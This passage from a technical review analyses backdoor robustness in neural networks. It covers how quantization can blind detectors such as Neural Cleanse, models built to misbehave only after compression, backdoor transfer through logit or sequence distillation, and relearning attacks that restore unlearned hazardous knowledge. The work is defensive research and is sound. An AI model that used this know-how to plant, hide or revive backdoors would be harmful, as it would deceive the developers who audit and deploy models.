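Rounding to 8 bits made almost no difference. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed above 94% in six of the eight cases. On CIFAR-10, it fell by 16 points in AlexNet and 11 in MobileNetV2, more than their clean accuracy fell. MobileNetV2 on Tiny-ImageNet lost most of its clean accuracy, but the backdoor kept working. That network can't have been assigning every image to the target class, because that would have given it a clean accuracy of 0.5%.

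These results probably overstate how well backdoors survive quantization. Evans and Tanner put the trigger on 20% of the training images and trained the control models to show the backdoor at 8 and 4 bits as well as at full precision.

### Why a detector can fail before the backdoor does

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, rounded their networks only after training. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes. In each case, they added a small white square to 10% of the training images and relabelled those images as one target class. They then tested five defences on the full-precision network and on 8-bit and 4-bit versions:

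- Neural Cleanse searches, for each class, for the smallest patch that makes the network assign any image to that class. An unusually small patch suggests a backdoor.
- Activation Clustering checks whether the internal activations for a class split into two groups.
- Spectral Signatures checks for outliers along the main direction in which activations vary.
- STRIP blends an input with other images and flags it if the prediction remains unusually certain.
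- Fine-Pruning, which Liu and colleagues designed to remove backdoors, served here only as a detector that counts idle neurons.

| Dataset | Measure | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 90.8% | 90.8% | 52.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success rate | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Defences that detected the backdoor | Neural Cleanse | none | none |
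| GTSRB | Clean accuracy | 96.0% | 96.0% | 95.6% |
| GTSRB | Attack success rate | 99.4% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| GTSRB | Defences that detected the backdoor | Neural Cleanse | none | Neural Cleanse |

Pandey and Ye conclude that 8-bit quantization neutralises all five defences they tested while leaving the backdoors intact. But four of the five had already failed at full precision, perhaps because they were run on standard settings without tuning. Only the Neural Cleanse results can therefore show how quantization affects a defence.

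On the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse gave the target class a patch size of 215.6, compared with a median of 282.1 across all classes. The difference is 4.3 times the typical deviation of 15.4, well above the threshold of 2. On the 8-bit network, every class had the same patch size, 27.9, so no class stood out.

Pandey and Ye suggest that rounding creates flat regions in the loss, where gradients give the search little direction. But 4-bit rounding is much coarser, and patch sizes still differed between classes in the 4-bit network. A simpler explanation is that the software did not supply the gradients. Pandey and Ye ran the 8-bit network with integer routines but simulated the 4-bit one by rounding its weights and computing in 32-bit arithmetic. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) notes that current tools do not directly support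 gradient computation for quantized models. Without gradients, the search would have no information about the classes and could easily return the same patch size for all of them. If so, a defender could probably get the detector working again by converting the 8-bit weights back to 32-bit numbers, which keeps their rounded values.

The 8-bit version may also have differed very little from the original. Pandey and Ye used PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which normally converts fully connected layers but not convolutions, and ResNet-18 has only one fully connected layer. That would explain why neither accuracy nor attack success changed by even a tenth of a point.

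The 4-bit failure on CIFAR-10 has a different cause. The target class's patch size hardly changed, from 215.6 to 222.9, but the typical deviation between classes more than doubled to 33.9, and one clean class's patch shrank to 189.5, smaller than the target's. The target class no longer stood out because rounding had damaged the network's handling of the clean classes. Neural Cleanse still worked on GTSRB, where 4-bit rounding lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points.

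A backdoor works as long as the trigger gives the target class the highest score, and that score often leads by a wide margin. To detect the backdoor, Neural Cleanse needs usable gradients, a successful search for every class and a clear difference between the results. Rounding can disrupt any of these without changing the network's response to the trigger.

### Backdoors in quantized language models

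Backdoors in language models are less robust to rounding, at least in some tests. *CROW* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2024) used 4-bit quantization as a baseline defence for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model. Quantization cut the success rate of a backdoor that made the model refuse harmless requests from 94.5% to 46.1% with one type of trigger and from 99.0% to 56.9% with another. The success rate of a backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers fell from 65.0% to 31.5%, while the same model's helpfulness score fell only from 2.72 to 2.33 out of 10.

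Rounding therefore damaged the sentiment backdoor much more than general helpfulness, which is some evidence of selective removal. But quantization wasn't a reliable defence. In the 13-billion-weight CodeLlama, it only slightly reduced the success rate, initially 73%, of a backdoor that inserted a line of code. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven defences, including 4-bit quantization, and found existing defences largely ineffective, particularly against backdoors that disable refusals.

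The difference from the image classifiers may come from how the backdoors were trained. Min and colleagues poisoned only 500 of 52,000 training instructions, less than 1%, and used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a compact correction to the existing weights. If this moved the weights only a short distance, an equally small change could remove the backdoor, since reversing the update would remove it. Rounding can erase small updates. With a step of 0.1, for example, an update from 0.31 to 0.34 disappears because both values round to 0.3. But an update from 0.34 to 0.36 grows, because the values round to 0.3 and 0.4, so rounding doesn't reliably undo fine-tuning. Min and colleagues did not compare the size of the update with the rounding error, so this explanation is untested.

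*On Jailbreaking Quantized Language Models Through Fault Injection Attacks* (2025) reports a similar difference between 8-bit and 4-bit rounding. Harmful changes to the weights of two small language models kept their effect after 8-bit rounding, but 4-bit rounding cut the attack success rate from 84.9% to 39.6% in one model and from 86.8% to 62.3% in the other.

The image experiments are a useful test of the margin argument, but we can't use them to predict how often a language model's backdoor will survive. A classifier makes one decision per image, whereas errors can build up over a language model's answer. The detector results transfer even less directly, because Neural Cleanse adjusts pixels smoothly and checks a short list of classes, while a language model reads discrete tokens and can misbehave in many ways.

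### Behaviour that appears only after compression

Compression can add behaviour as well as remove it. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) describes how someone can prepare a model to behave well at full precision and badly once compressed.

Rounding can also add behaviour by accident. Suppose the traffic-sign network from the first example is given a faded stop sign with no Post-it note, which produces the inputs −2 and 5. With the original weights, "stop" scores 2.80 and "speed limit" scores 2.74. After rounding, "stop" drops to 2.6 and "speed limit" rises to 2.9, so the network misreads the sign. The same rounding left the backdoor intact, but it causes a new mistake here because the original margin was only 0.06.

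The bound on weight changes can rule out such effects when compression is very light. Evans and Tanner applied it to a ResNet-18 that had been prepared to misbehave after pruning. For one image, they used it to prove that removing 10% of the weights could not change the network's answer. The answer changed once 17% were removed. Most quantization changes the weights too much for such a guarantee. *ReQOR* (2026) instead proposes a repair for language models whose backdoors become active after quantization.

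Pandey and Ye recommend running backdoor detectors before quantization. This avoids the problem with gradients, but it could miss a backdoor that only becomes active after quantization. A defender could also convert the rounded weights back to 32-bit numbers and test those. This would keep any behaviour that rounding had activated and let the detector use gradients.

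## Distilling a student from a backdoored teacher

A distilled student usually starts from weights that never contained the backdoor, unlike a pruned or quantized copy of a backdoored network. Someone who distils a model from an untrusted source might therefore hope to get its abilities without its backdoor.

### What the loss leaves out

The student trains on a set of *transfer inputs*, which are usually ordinary prompts. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of these inputs that contain the trigger, and let $p_x$ and $q_x$ be the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token on input $x$. The average loss then splits into two parts:

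$$\mathcal{L} = \varepsilon\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{triggered}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q_x)\big] + (1-\varepsilon)\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{untriggered}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_x\,\|\,q_x)\big].$$

If no transfer input contains the trigger, $\varepsilon$ is zero and the first part disappears. If the backdoor also leaves the teacher's outputs on untriggered inputs unchanged, the second part is the same as with a clean teacher. Logit distillation would then produce the same student whether or not the teacher had a backdoor.

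The share $\varepsilon$ plays the same role as $f$ in the ideal compressor described earlier. Suppose that ignoring the trigger raises the student's loss by 5 on each triggered prompt. If 150 of 3,000 prompts contain the trigger, the average loss rises by 0.25, so training pushes the student toward learning the backdoor. If none do, the average loss doesn't rise, regardless of the student's size or how many steps of computation the backdoor takes.

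The argument fails if the student starts as a pruned copy of the backdoored teacher, because the copy may already contain the backdoor and the loss doesn't penalize it. It also fails if the backdoor slightly changes the teacher's answers to ordinary prompts, because the student then trains on those changes.

### Six backdoored teachers

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025), De Muri, Vero and colleagues distilled six backdoored Llama 2 models, five of them from the BackdoorLLM benchmark. Each backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The students started as clean copies of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model and learned by logit distillation on Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions. The table gives the percentage of 300 harmful requests that each model answered, without and with the trigger.

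| Backdoor | Trigger | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | a rare word | 2.7 → 23.3 | 3.0 → 0.7 |
| MTBA | any one of three terms | 5.0 → 10.3 | 4.3 → 4.3 |
| CTBA | the same three terms together | 5.3 → 36.7 | 4.3 → 3.7 |
| Sleeper | a phrase giving the year as 2024 | 4.7 → 21.0 | 3.7 → 5.7 |
| VPI | a mention of OpenAI | 3.3 → 19.3 | 2.0 → 5.0 |
| RLHF-p | a code word at the end | 12.7 → 93.3 | 1.3 → 2.0 |

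With the trigger present, every student answered fewer than 6% of the requests. The trigger raised the Sleeper teacher's answer rate by 16.3 percentage points and its student's by 2 points, or about six requests.

Shrinking the model can't explain this, because the students were as large as their teachers. Distillation also passed on other properties. The RLHF-p teacher scored 38% on MMLU, compared with 46% for the original Llama 2 model, and its student also dropped to 38%. The teacher's backdoor worked 93% of the time, but the student didn't learn it.

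De Muri and colleagues attribute the loss to the transfer data, since the trigger terms appear in only about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. The data probably lacked harmful requests too, so the student would have had little chance to learn how its teacher responds to them. Even without the trigger, the RLHF-p teacher answered 12.7% of harmful requests, but its student answered only 1.3%.

Backdoors whose triggers consist of common words can transfer, however, with success rates of up to about 60% in the students.

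### Sampled text and full probabilities

The form of distillation matters as well as the prompts. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared sequence and logit distillation, each on 3,000 ordinary questions and on 3,000 number sequences that the teacher had continued. Their teachers, a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights and a 4B Gemma model, refused harmless requests when a trigger was present. The four triggers were a combination of common words, a nonsense word and two five-digit numbers.

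The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts that each student refused. All columns except the last are for the common-word trigger.

| Student | Before distillation | Sequence, numbers | Sequence, questions | Logits, numbers | Logits, questions | Logits, questions, rare triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.7B | 0.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 69.0 | 10.5–17.0 |
| Qwen 0.6B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.5 | 19.0 | 6.5–11.0 |
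| Gemma 4B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 85.5 | 41.5–46.0 |
| Gemma 2B | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 56.5 | 17.0–27.0 |

Averaged over all four triggers, students trained on the teacher's text refused 1.7% of triggered prompts, slightly less than the 2.2% they refused before distillation. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities refused 20.5%.

Both forms of distillation have the same aim on average. If the teacher samples a token $v$ from its distribution $p$, the student's expected loss is

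$$\mathbb{E}_{v \sim p}\big[-\ln q(v)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + H(p),$$

where $H(p)$, the teacher's own uncertainty, doesn't depend on the student. What differs is the amount of noise. Suppose that one common word from the trigger raises the teacher's chance of starting a refusal from 0.1% to 1%, and that 300 of the 3,000 prompts contain this word. The sampled text would then include about three refusals of these prompts where a clean teacher would produce 0.3 on average, a difference that training could easily miss. A logit-distilled student, by contrast, trains on the raised probability in all 300 cases.

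If noise is the main obstacle, enough sampled text should transmit a backdoor too. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this. They trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, then trained students only on number sequences from those teachers, which contained no names or French. After logit distillation on about 90,000 sequences, the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and never on prompts with male names or no names. The teachers did so on 95.5% of prompts with female names. A student trained on sampled text needed 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many, and reached 17.0% at its best checkpoint and 8.5% at its last.

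In these experiments $\varepsilon$ was zero, so the backdoor must have passed through the untriggered part of the loss. The conditions favoured transfer, because Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the teacher's answers that were most characteristic of it. Teacher and student also came from the same base model, and *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that traits pass through unrelated data most consistently in that case. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) reports that a backdoor in an image classifier can also reach a student through images without the trigger, if those images differ from the teacher's training images.

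### What the refusing students learned

This may explain why even rare triggers worked on some of Mansurov and colleagues' students. The backdoored teachers' predictions had changed on ordinary prompts too. Given an untriggered prompt, the teachers assigned each word-piece of the planted refusal sentence a typical probability of 0.76 (Qwen) or 0.61 (Gemma). The original models, which had not been trained to respond to the trigger, assigned 0.007 and 0.04 even when it was present. These averages overstate the signal the students received, because a refusal's later words become likely once it has begun, and ordinary answers never reach those words. But a small rise in the probability of the first word could still have taught the students something.

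It is less clear whether the students learned the backdoor itself. None produced the planted sentence word for word. Their refusals were paraphrases, and some replied that they didn't understand the question, which is a reasonable response to a prompt with stray words. The 1.7B Qwen students named the trigger as the problem in 14 of 60 refusals of prompts with rare triggers, for example by objecting that a nonsense word was not valid SQL.

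The undistilled models answered these prompts, so distillation caused the refusals. Mansurov and colleagues take the refusals as evidence that the backdoor transferred along with an invented explanation. But the students might have become more likely to refuse any odd-looking prompt. Distinguishing the two possibilities would require inserting other nonsense words and numbers and checking whether the students refused those prompts too.

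### Knowledge that passes through text

Sequence distillation transmitted almost no triggered refusals, but it did transmit some benchmark performance. In a separate experiment, Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on school science questions from ARC-Challenge and tested students on questions that neither teacher nor student had seen. Distillation on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised the 0.6B Qwen student's score from 50.0% to 57.3%, and distillation on the number sequences alone raised it to 56.3%. With a teacher that had no benchmark training, the student scored 49.2% and 47.4% respectively, so the extra training alone didn't cause the gains. The Gemma students gained less than one point, perhaps because they already scored 78–89%.

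On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, sequence distillation raised scores by 3 to 5 points on average. This evidence is weaker because the test has only 198 questions and the students started close to the 25% expected from guessing. With number sequences, the 0.6B student gained 1.5 points more from the benchmark-trained teacher than from the clean one, a difference of about three questions.

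Mansurov and colleagues suggest that benchmark training changes a teacher's outputs on many kinds of input, whereas a backdoor changes them mainly when the trigger is present. Benchmark training therefore has a larger effect on the untriggered part of the split loss. Whether a behaviour passes through a small sample of text would then depend on how many kinds of input it affects. Answering science questions surely takes at least as much computation as recognising a nonsense word, so if distillation favoured behaviour that needs less computation, we would expect the opposite result.

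### Smaller students

The student's size might still matter. When Mansurov and colleagues used logit distillation on ordinary questions, the smaller student refused less often than the student the same size as the teacher, for all four triggers in both model families. With the common-word trigger, the smaller Qwen student refused 19% of the time and the same-size one 69%. For Gemma, the rates were 56.5% and 85.5%. We would expect this difference if a smaller network has less room for rarely needed computation.

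But a smaller student might also copy *everything* less accurately. Experiments with image classifiers disagree. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (2019) found that small students matched the largest teachers much less closely than smaller ones, and concluded that the students lacked capacity. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), doubling a student's depth improved agreement with the teacher by only 2–3%, and even students the same size as their teachers were imperfect copies. *Student Capacity Moderates Knowledge Distillation Effectiveness* (2026) found about the same agreement across four combinations of teacher and student size. All three measured agreement on ordinary images, so they don't show whether a small student loses rare behaviour first.

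Mansurov and colleagues' comparison also varies more than size. Their same-size students started from the same checkpoint as the teacher, while the smaller students started from other weights. The number-sequence results suggest that a shared starting point can make transfer easier. A common-word trigger can transfer without one, since the 2B Gemma student refused 56.5% of the time, but the shared starting point could still explain some or all of the gap between the same-size and smaller students.

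Most of these results also come from a single training run each, and training settings can have large effects. In one of De Muri and colleagues' students, changing only the learning rate moved a common-word backdoor's success rate between 24% and 79%. The 79% success rate came with a drop in MMLU score from 60% to 38%.

A fairer test would include a student that is the same size as the teacher but starts from unrelated weights. It would also compare backdoor rates between students that match the teacher equally well on ordinary prompts. If the smaller student still had a weaker backdoor, size would be a more convincing explanation.

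### Students trained without a teacher

When the transfer prompts contain the trigger, a student may learn the backdoor directly from those examples. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distinguished this from inheriting the backdoor from a teacher by training some students without one.

Their trigger was a rare two-letter string, placed at the end of the instruction or at a random point in it, and the planted behaviour was a fixed refusal. They distilled teachers with 3 to 4 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, into students with 0.5 to 1 billion. Of the 3,000 transfer prompts, 150 contained the trigger. The students trained without a teacher received the same prompts, with human-written answers to the ordinary ones and the fixed refusal for the triggered ones.

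Sumit and colleagues also checked whether a student responded to this particular string or to any odd one. They measured *selectivity*,

$$S = A - \tfrac{1}{6}\sum_{j=1}^{6} C_j,$$

where $A$ is the refusal rate with the trigger and $C_j$ is the rate with the $j$-th of six other two-letter strings. A model that refused 95% of prompts with the trigger and 44% of those with the other strings would have a selectivity of 0.51. The table gives averages over three runs.

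| Student and trigger position | Refusal with trigger, distilled | Refusal with trigger, no teacher | Selectivity, distilled | Selectivity, no teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B, end | 95% | 10% | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama 1B, end | 97% | 92% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 1B, end | 97% | 88% | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Qwen 0.5B, random | 16% | 8% | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Llama 1B, random | 47% | 15% | 0.19 | 0.03 |
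| Gemma 1B, random | 79% | 31% | 0.54 | 0.10 |

With the trigger at the end, the distilled Llama student had a nearly perfect backdoor, but the student without a teacher learned almost the same one from 150 examples. Measuring only the distilled student would therefore wrongly suggest that it had inherited the backdoor. With the trigger at random positions, the teacher did contribute in Llama and Gemma, probably because the backdoor is harder to learn from 150 examples when their contexts vary.

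Even when a student has a backdoor, it can be narrower than its teacher's. Gemma teachers trained with the trigger at the end also refused 44–89% of prompts that had it in the middle, but their students refused only 10–14% of those prompts. Students without a teacher had the same restriction, so for Gemma, at least, it seems to come from the examples rather than from a shortage of capacity, which could produce a simpler rule. Qwen teachers trained with the trigger at the end refused almost any prompt that ended in two odd letters, whereas their students refused fewer than half of the prompts with strings other than the trigger.

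The Qwen student with the trigger at the end most clearly needed its teacher. Sumit and colleagues trained another version on the teacher's text without its probabilities, and it refused 62% of triggered prompts. This version had the same triggered examples as the student without a teacher, so the improvement must have come from the 2,850 ordinary answers. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a small student fits another model's text more easily than human writing, which leaves more capacity for the few triggered examples. If so, limited capacity does affect whether a backdoor is learned, but they didn't rewrite the human answers in the teacher's style to test this.

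When none of the transfer prompts contained the trigger, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero in every family. Rare triggers did work on Mansurov and colleagues' students, but the two results may not conflict. Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the exact planted refusal, and Mansurov and colleagues' students also scored zero on a similarly strict measure. Sumit and colleagues' smaller students also started from different weights than their teachers, which makes transfer through ordinary answers less likely.

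### Cost or absence from the data

The best evidence on this question comes from varying the number of triggered prompts while keeping the student and the backdoor the same. Sumit and colleagues did this with the 0.5B Qwen student and the trigger at the end:

| Triggered prompts out of 3,000 | Refusal with trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 60 | 7% |
| 150 | 95% |
| 300 | 98% |

Recognising the string and refusing took the same computation in every row. A student with half a billion weights was large enough to do it, since it refused almost every time once it had seen enough examples. The backdoor is therefore missing at the top of the table because the data didn't contain it. The same explanation fits De Muri and colleagues' students, which had as many weights as their teachers and still didn't acquire the backdoors.

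So distillation on clean prompts can keep a backdoor out of the student without acting as a speed prior. This protection depends on how much the prompts and the teacher's answers reveal about the backdoor, and it is weaker in logit distillation because logits reveal more. Distillation doesn't protect the student from behaviour that affects the teacher's ordinary answers, because the student trains on that behaviour directly.

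These experiments don't rule out that the amount of computation a backdoor needs affects whether it survives distillation, because all the backdoors needed little. A direct test would be to train a teacher with two backdoors that appear equally often in the transfer data and cause the same response. One could respond to a particular word, and the other to a property that takes many steps to work out, such as whether the numbers in the prompt add up to a multiple of seven. If students with fewer layers lost the second backdoor well before the first, while matching the teacher equally well on ordinary prompts, that would be evidence that distillation into a shallower network penalises computation.

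## Removing a capability by unlearning and then distilling

A student that never sees a backdoor's trigger usually fails to learn the backdoor. But developers also want to remove knowledge that many ordinary documents touch on, such as the biology of dangerous pathogens. *Unlearning* is further training meant to remove such a capability from a finished model. It uses a *forget set*, which contains examples of what the model should lose, and a *retain set*, which contains examples of what it should keep. The usual objective is

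$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}}$ is high while the model still shows the unwanted knowledge, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is high if it gets worse at everything else, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

### Knowledge that comes back

A model can score badly on an unlearned topic and still store most of the knowledge. To check for this, researchers run a *relearning attack*, which briefly fine-tunes the model on the unlearned material or something similar. A model that still stores the knowledge recovers it faster than one that has to learn it from scratch.

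*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) gives typical figures for a model with 7 billion weights, tested on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark used as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Unlearning with NPO, a method that treats the forget set as examples of bad answers, left the model with 26% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Three passes of relearning raised this to 51%, and in a separate test, 60 relearning examples raised it to 63%.

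The attacker may not need the forgotten material to restore a capability. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, brought back harmful answers by fine-tuning an unlearned model on public medical articles. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), describes a case in which 10 unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous capabilities. In another case from the survey, an attacker removed certain directions from the model's internal activations without changing its weights. Accuracy on the biology questions returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning, so the unlearning had evidently destroyed very little of the model's knowledge.

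### Imitating a model that never learned

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested whether a better forget loss would solve the problem, using an ideal target that real developers don't have. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, with Korean as the capability to remove. They also trained an *oracle*, a model of the same design trained only on the English. In a parallel experiment, a model with 300 million weights learned all four arithmetic operations, while its oracle was trained on addition and subtraction but not multiplication or division.

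Lee and colleagues then used logit distillation to train two students to imitate the English-only oracle on English and Korean text. One student started as the bilingual model, and the other started from random weights. The KL loss approached zero for both, so their outputs nearly matched the oracle's, including on Korean.

Lee and colleagues then ran the relearning attack, which was 500 training steps on about 8 million tokens of Korean. They tried ten learning rates and counted the result that was best for the attacker. The student that had started as the bilingual model relearned Korean quickly, while the one that had started from random weights took about as long as the oracle. The arithmetic models showed the same pattern.

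Two models can therefore behave alike on the forbidden inputs and still differ greatly in how easily someone can restore the capability. The KL loss compares only outputs, so it doesn't measure what the weights store. The bilingual model could have matched the oracle's outputs by keeping most of its processing of Korean and blocking the last stage, and a few training steps would then remove the block.

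### Unlearned models as teachers

In practice, the teacher has to be a model that has gone through ordinary unlearning. Lee and colleagues tried three methods:

- GradDiff raises the model's loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set.
- MaxEnt trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set.
- RMU pushes the model's internal activations on the forget set in a random direction and keeps those on the retain set close to the original.

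MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. These models use the Gemma vocabulary of roughly 256,000 tokens, so guessing evenly among them would give a loss of ln 256,000 ≈ 12.45. The teacher's predictions on Korean text therefore contained almost no information about Korean. In arithmetic, MaxEnt cut accuracy on multiplication and division from 87% to about 1%, and on addition and subtraction from 88% to 80%.

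Lee and colleagues distilled each unlearned model into a student with random weights, using the original mixture of training text. They call this *Unlearn-and-Distill*. Every student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and some came close to the oracle. The weakest result was for RMU in arithmetic. The teacher in that case had kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and it still got 6.8% of multiplication and division right. Lee and colleagues suggest that distillation works less well when the teacher has unlearned badly.

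The students lose the capability here because the teacher's answers to the forbidden inputs are close to noise. They still train heavily on those inputs, since about half of the transfer text is Korean. In most of the backdoor experiments, by contrast, the students lost the backdoor because the transfer prompts rarely or never contained the trigger.

### Same size, different starting point

Distillation often produces a smaller model, but these students had exactly as many weights and layers as their teachers, so limited capacity does not explain the result. The oracle experiment shows this especially clearly because its two students had the same size, loss and training text and differed only in their starting weights. Only the student with fresh weights resisted relearning.

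A penalty on computation can't explain this difference. Both students run the same number of layers for each token, and reading Korean takes as many operations per token as reading English. A smaller student with fresh weights might also resist relearning, but Lee and colleagues didn't test one, and its resistance might have nothing to do with its size.

Training a student from fresh weights takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues gave each student as many update steps as the corresponding model had received in pretraining, the initial training on a large body of text. The method does save labelling, because unlearning needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas retraining a model without the unwanted material requires finding all of it first.

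### Damaging the old weights partway

To lower the compute needed, Lee and colleagues looked for a middle course between keeping the old weights and discarding them. Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs the copy by distilling from the undamaged one. The damage follows the formula

$$\theta' = (1-\alpha)\,\theta + \alpha\beta N,$$

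where $\theta$ is a weight of the unlearned model, $N$ is random noise of the kind used to initialise a new network, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weight to remove, and $\beta$ scales the noise.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.6 and $\beta$ is 0.1. A weight of 0.100 with a noise value of −0.05 becomes 0.4 × 0.100 − 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.037. A weight of −0.005 with a noise value of 0.05 becomes −0.002 + 0.003 = 0.001. The large weight shrinks but keeps its sign, while the small one's original value is almost entirely lost. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, noise replaces every weight, which is the same as starting from scratch.

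Distillation continues until the student reaches 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has gone through the pretraining data once. To measure robustness, Lee and colleagues compare scores on the forgotten capability after a relearning attack:

$$\text{robustness} = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}.$$

"Filtered" is the model that never saw the forbidden data. If, after the attack, the unlearned model had 80% accuracy on multiplication, the filtered model 50% and the UNDO model 56%, robustness would be (56 − 80) / (50 − 80) = 0.8.

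Greater damage made the models more robust but required more distillation. For Korean, even an $\alpha$ of 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. Repairing a model damaged with an $\alpha$ of 0.6 took about 35% of the pretraining data in the language experiment and 20% in the arithmetic experiment. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the compute. This saving is modest, and UNDO also needs a fully trained model to start from.

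UNDO gave a better trade-off than the other methods tested in both experiments. One of these, UNDIAL, also uses distillation but doesn't damage the whole network first. Two others, SAM and RepNoise, are designed to make the unlearned state harder to disturb, but they lost much of their effect after 500 steps of relearning. These comparisons support the idea that a distillation loss has to be combined with substantial damage to the old weights.

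### A test on hazardous knowledge

Korean and multiplication are easy to separate from English and addition. For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with about 2 billion weights, and measured its knowledge of biology and cybersecurity with the WMDP benchmark. They tried seven relearning attacks, which differed in the text, the length of the passages and whether the attacker disturbed the weights first. Adding UNDO to either MaxEnt or RMU made the models more resistant to relearning in both subjects.

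However, UNDO also reduced general ability, lowering the MMLU score by 4.88% on average, and some of the other methods reached a similar balance between ability and robustness. Lee and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of only 0.25 because the model didn't recover at higher values. The last column of the table subtracts the 25% expected from guessing.

| Damage ($\alpha$, no noise) | MMLU after distillation | Retained above guessing |
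|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 49% | 80% |
| 0.35 | 37% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 25% | 0% |

They attribute this to too little training. They could distil on only 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the 2 trillion that Google used to train Gemma-2-2B. The smaller experiments make it plausible that a developer with the original data and more compute could repair a heavily damaged model, but no one has shown this on a model of this size.

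Newer methods are meant to give the same resistance without training a new student. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, accuracy after relearning on 60 examples was 36% with a modified form of NPO and 63% with ordinary NPO. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) reports that an addition to the unlearning loss lowered accuracy on both the biology and cybersecurity questions after relearning, with little effect on MMLU. Distillation also had some success in *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025), where the accuracy of a model that handles both images and text rose only from 29.3% to 30.6% on forgotten images after relearning on 20% of them. None of these experiments repeats Lee and colleagues' comparison of fresh and old weights, and an attack with 60 examples is much weaker than one with millions of tokens.

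### Restricting only the distillation data

A simpler plan would be to skip unlearning and leave the forbidden material out of the transfer text. The student would start with fresh weights and never see a forbidden example. The same researchers tried this in a preliminary experiment with simple children's stories, but the student still performed well on the forbidden task. The plan worked better for removing Korean.

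They suspect that the difference depends on how similar the forbidden and permitted texts are. Suppose a teacher knows that a company has data centres in Oslo and Bergen, and a developer deletes every sentence about the Oslo site. For the last word of a remaining sentence, "The company has a data centre in Bergen", the teacher may give "Oslo" and "Bergen" a probability of 0.5 each. A student trained on the text alone sees only "Bergen", but one trained to match the teacher's logits also learns about Oslo. English text rarely reveals a teacher's Korean in this way, because Korean words are rarely plausible continuations.

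Filtering the transfer text therefore isn't equivalent to filtering the original training data. The teacher was already trained on the forbidden material, and its probabilities on harmless text can reveal that material, much as they transmitted backdoors through ordinary questions. Unlearning the teacher first should reduce this leak because it lowers the probability of "Oslo" itself, but the unlearning also has to change the teacher's predictions on harmless-looking sentences. In another of their experiments with children's stories, the researchers made a teacher unlearn stories about trees before distilling it, but the student was still vulnerable to relearning.

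### Filtering before pretraining

The leak disappears if no model in the chain has read the forbidden text. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) filtered out documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious keywords, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The strongest filter deleted all of these. A gentler version used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the last stage of training.

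The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text and showed no visible loss of other abilities. O'Brien and colleagues compared them with safeguards that disrupt a finished model's activations when the topic comes up, and found that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid those safeguards but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

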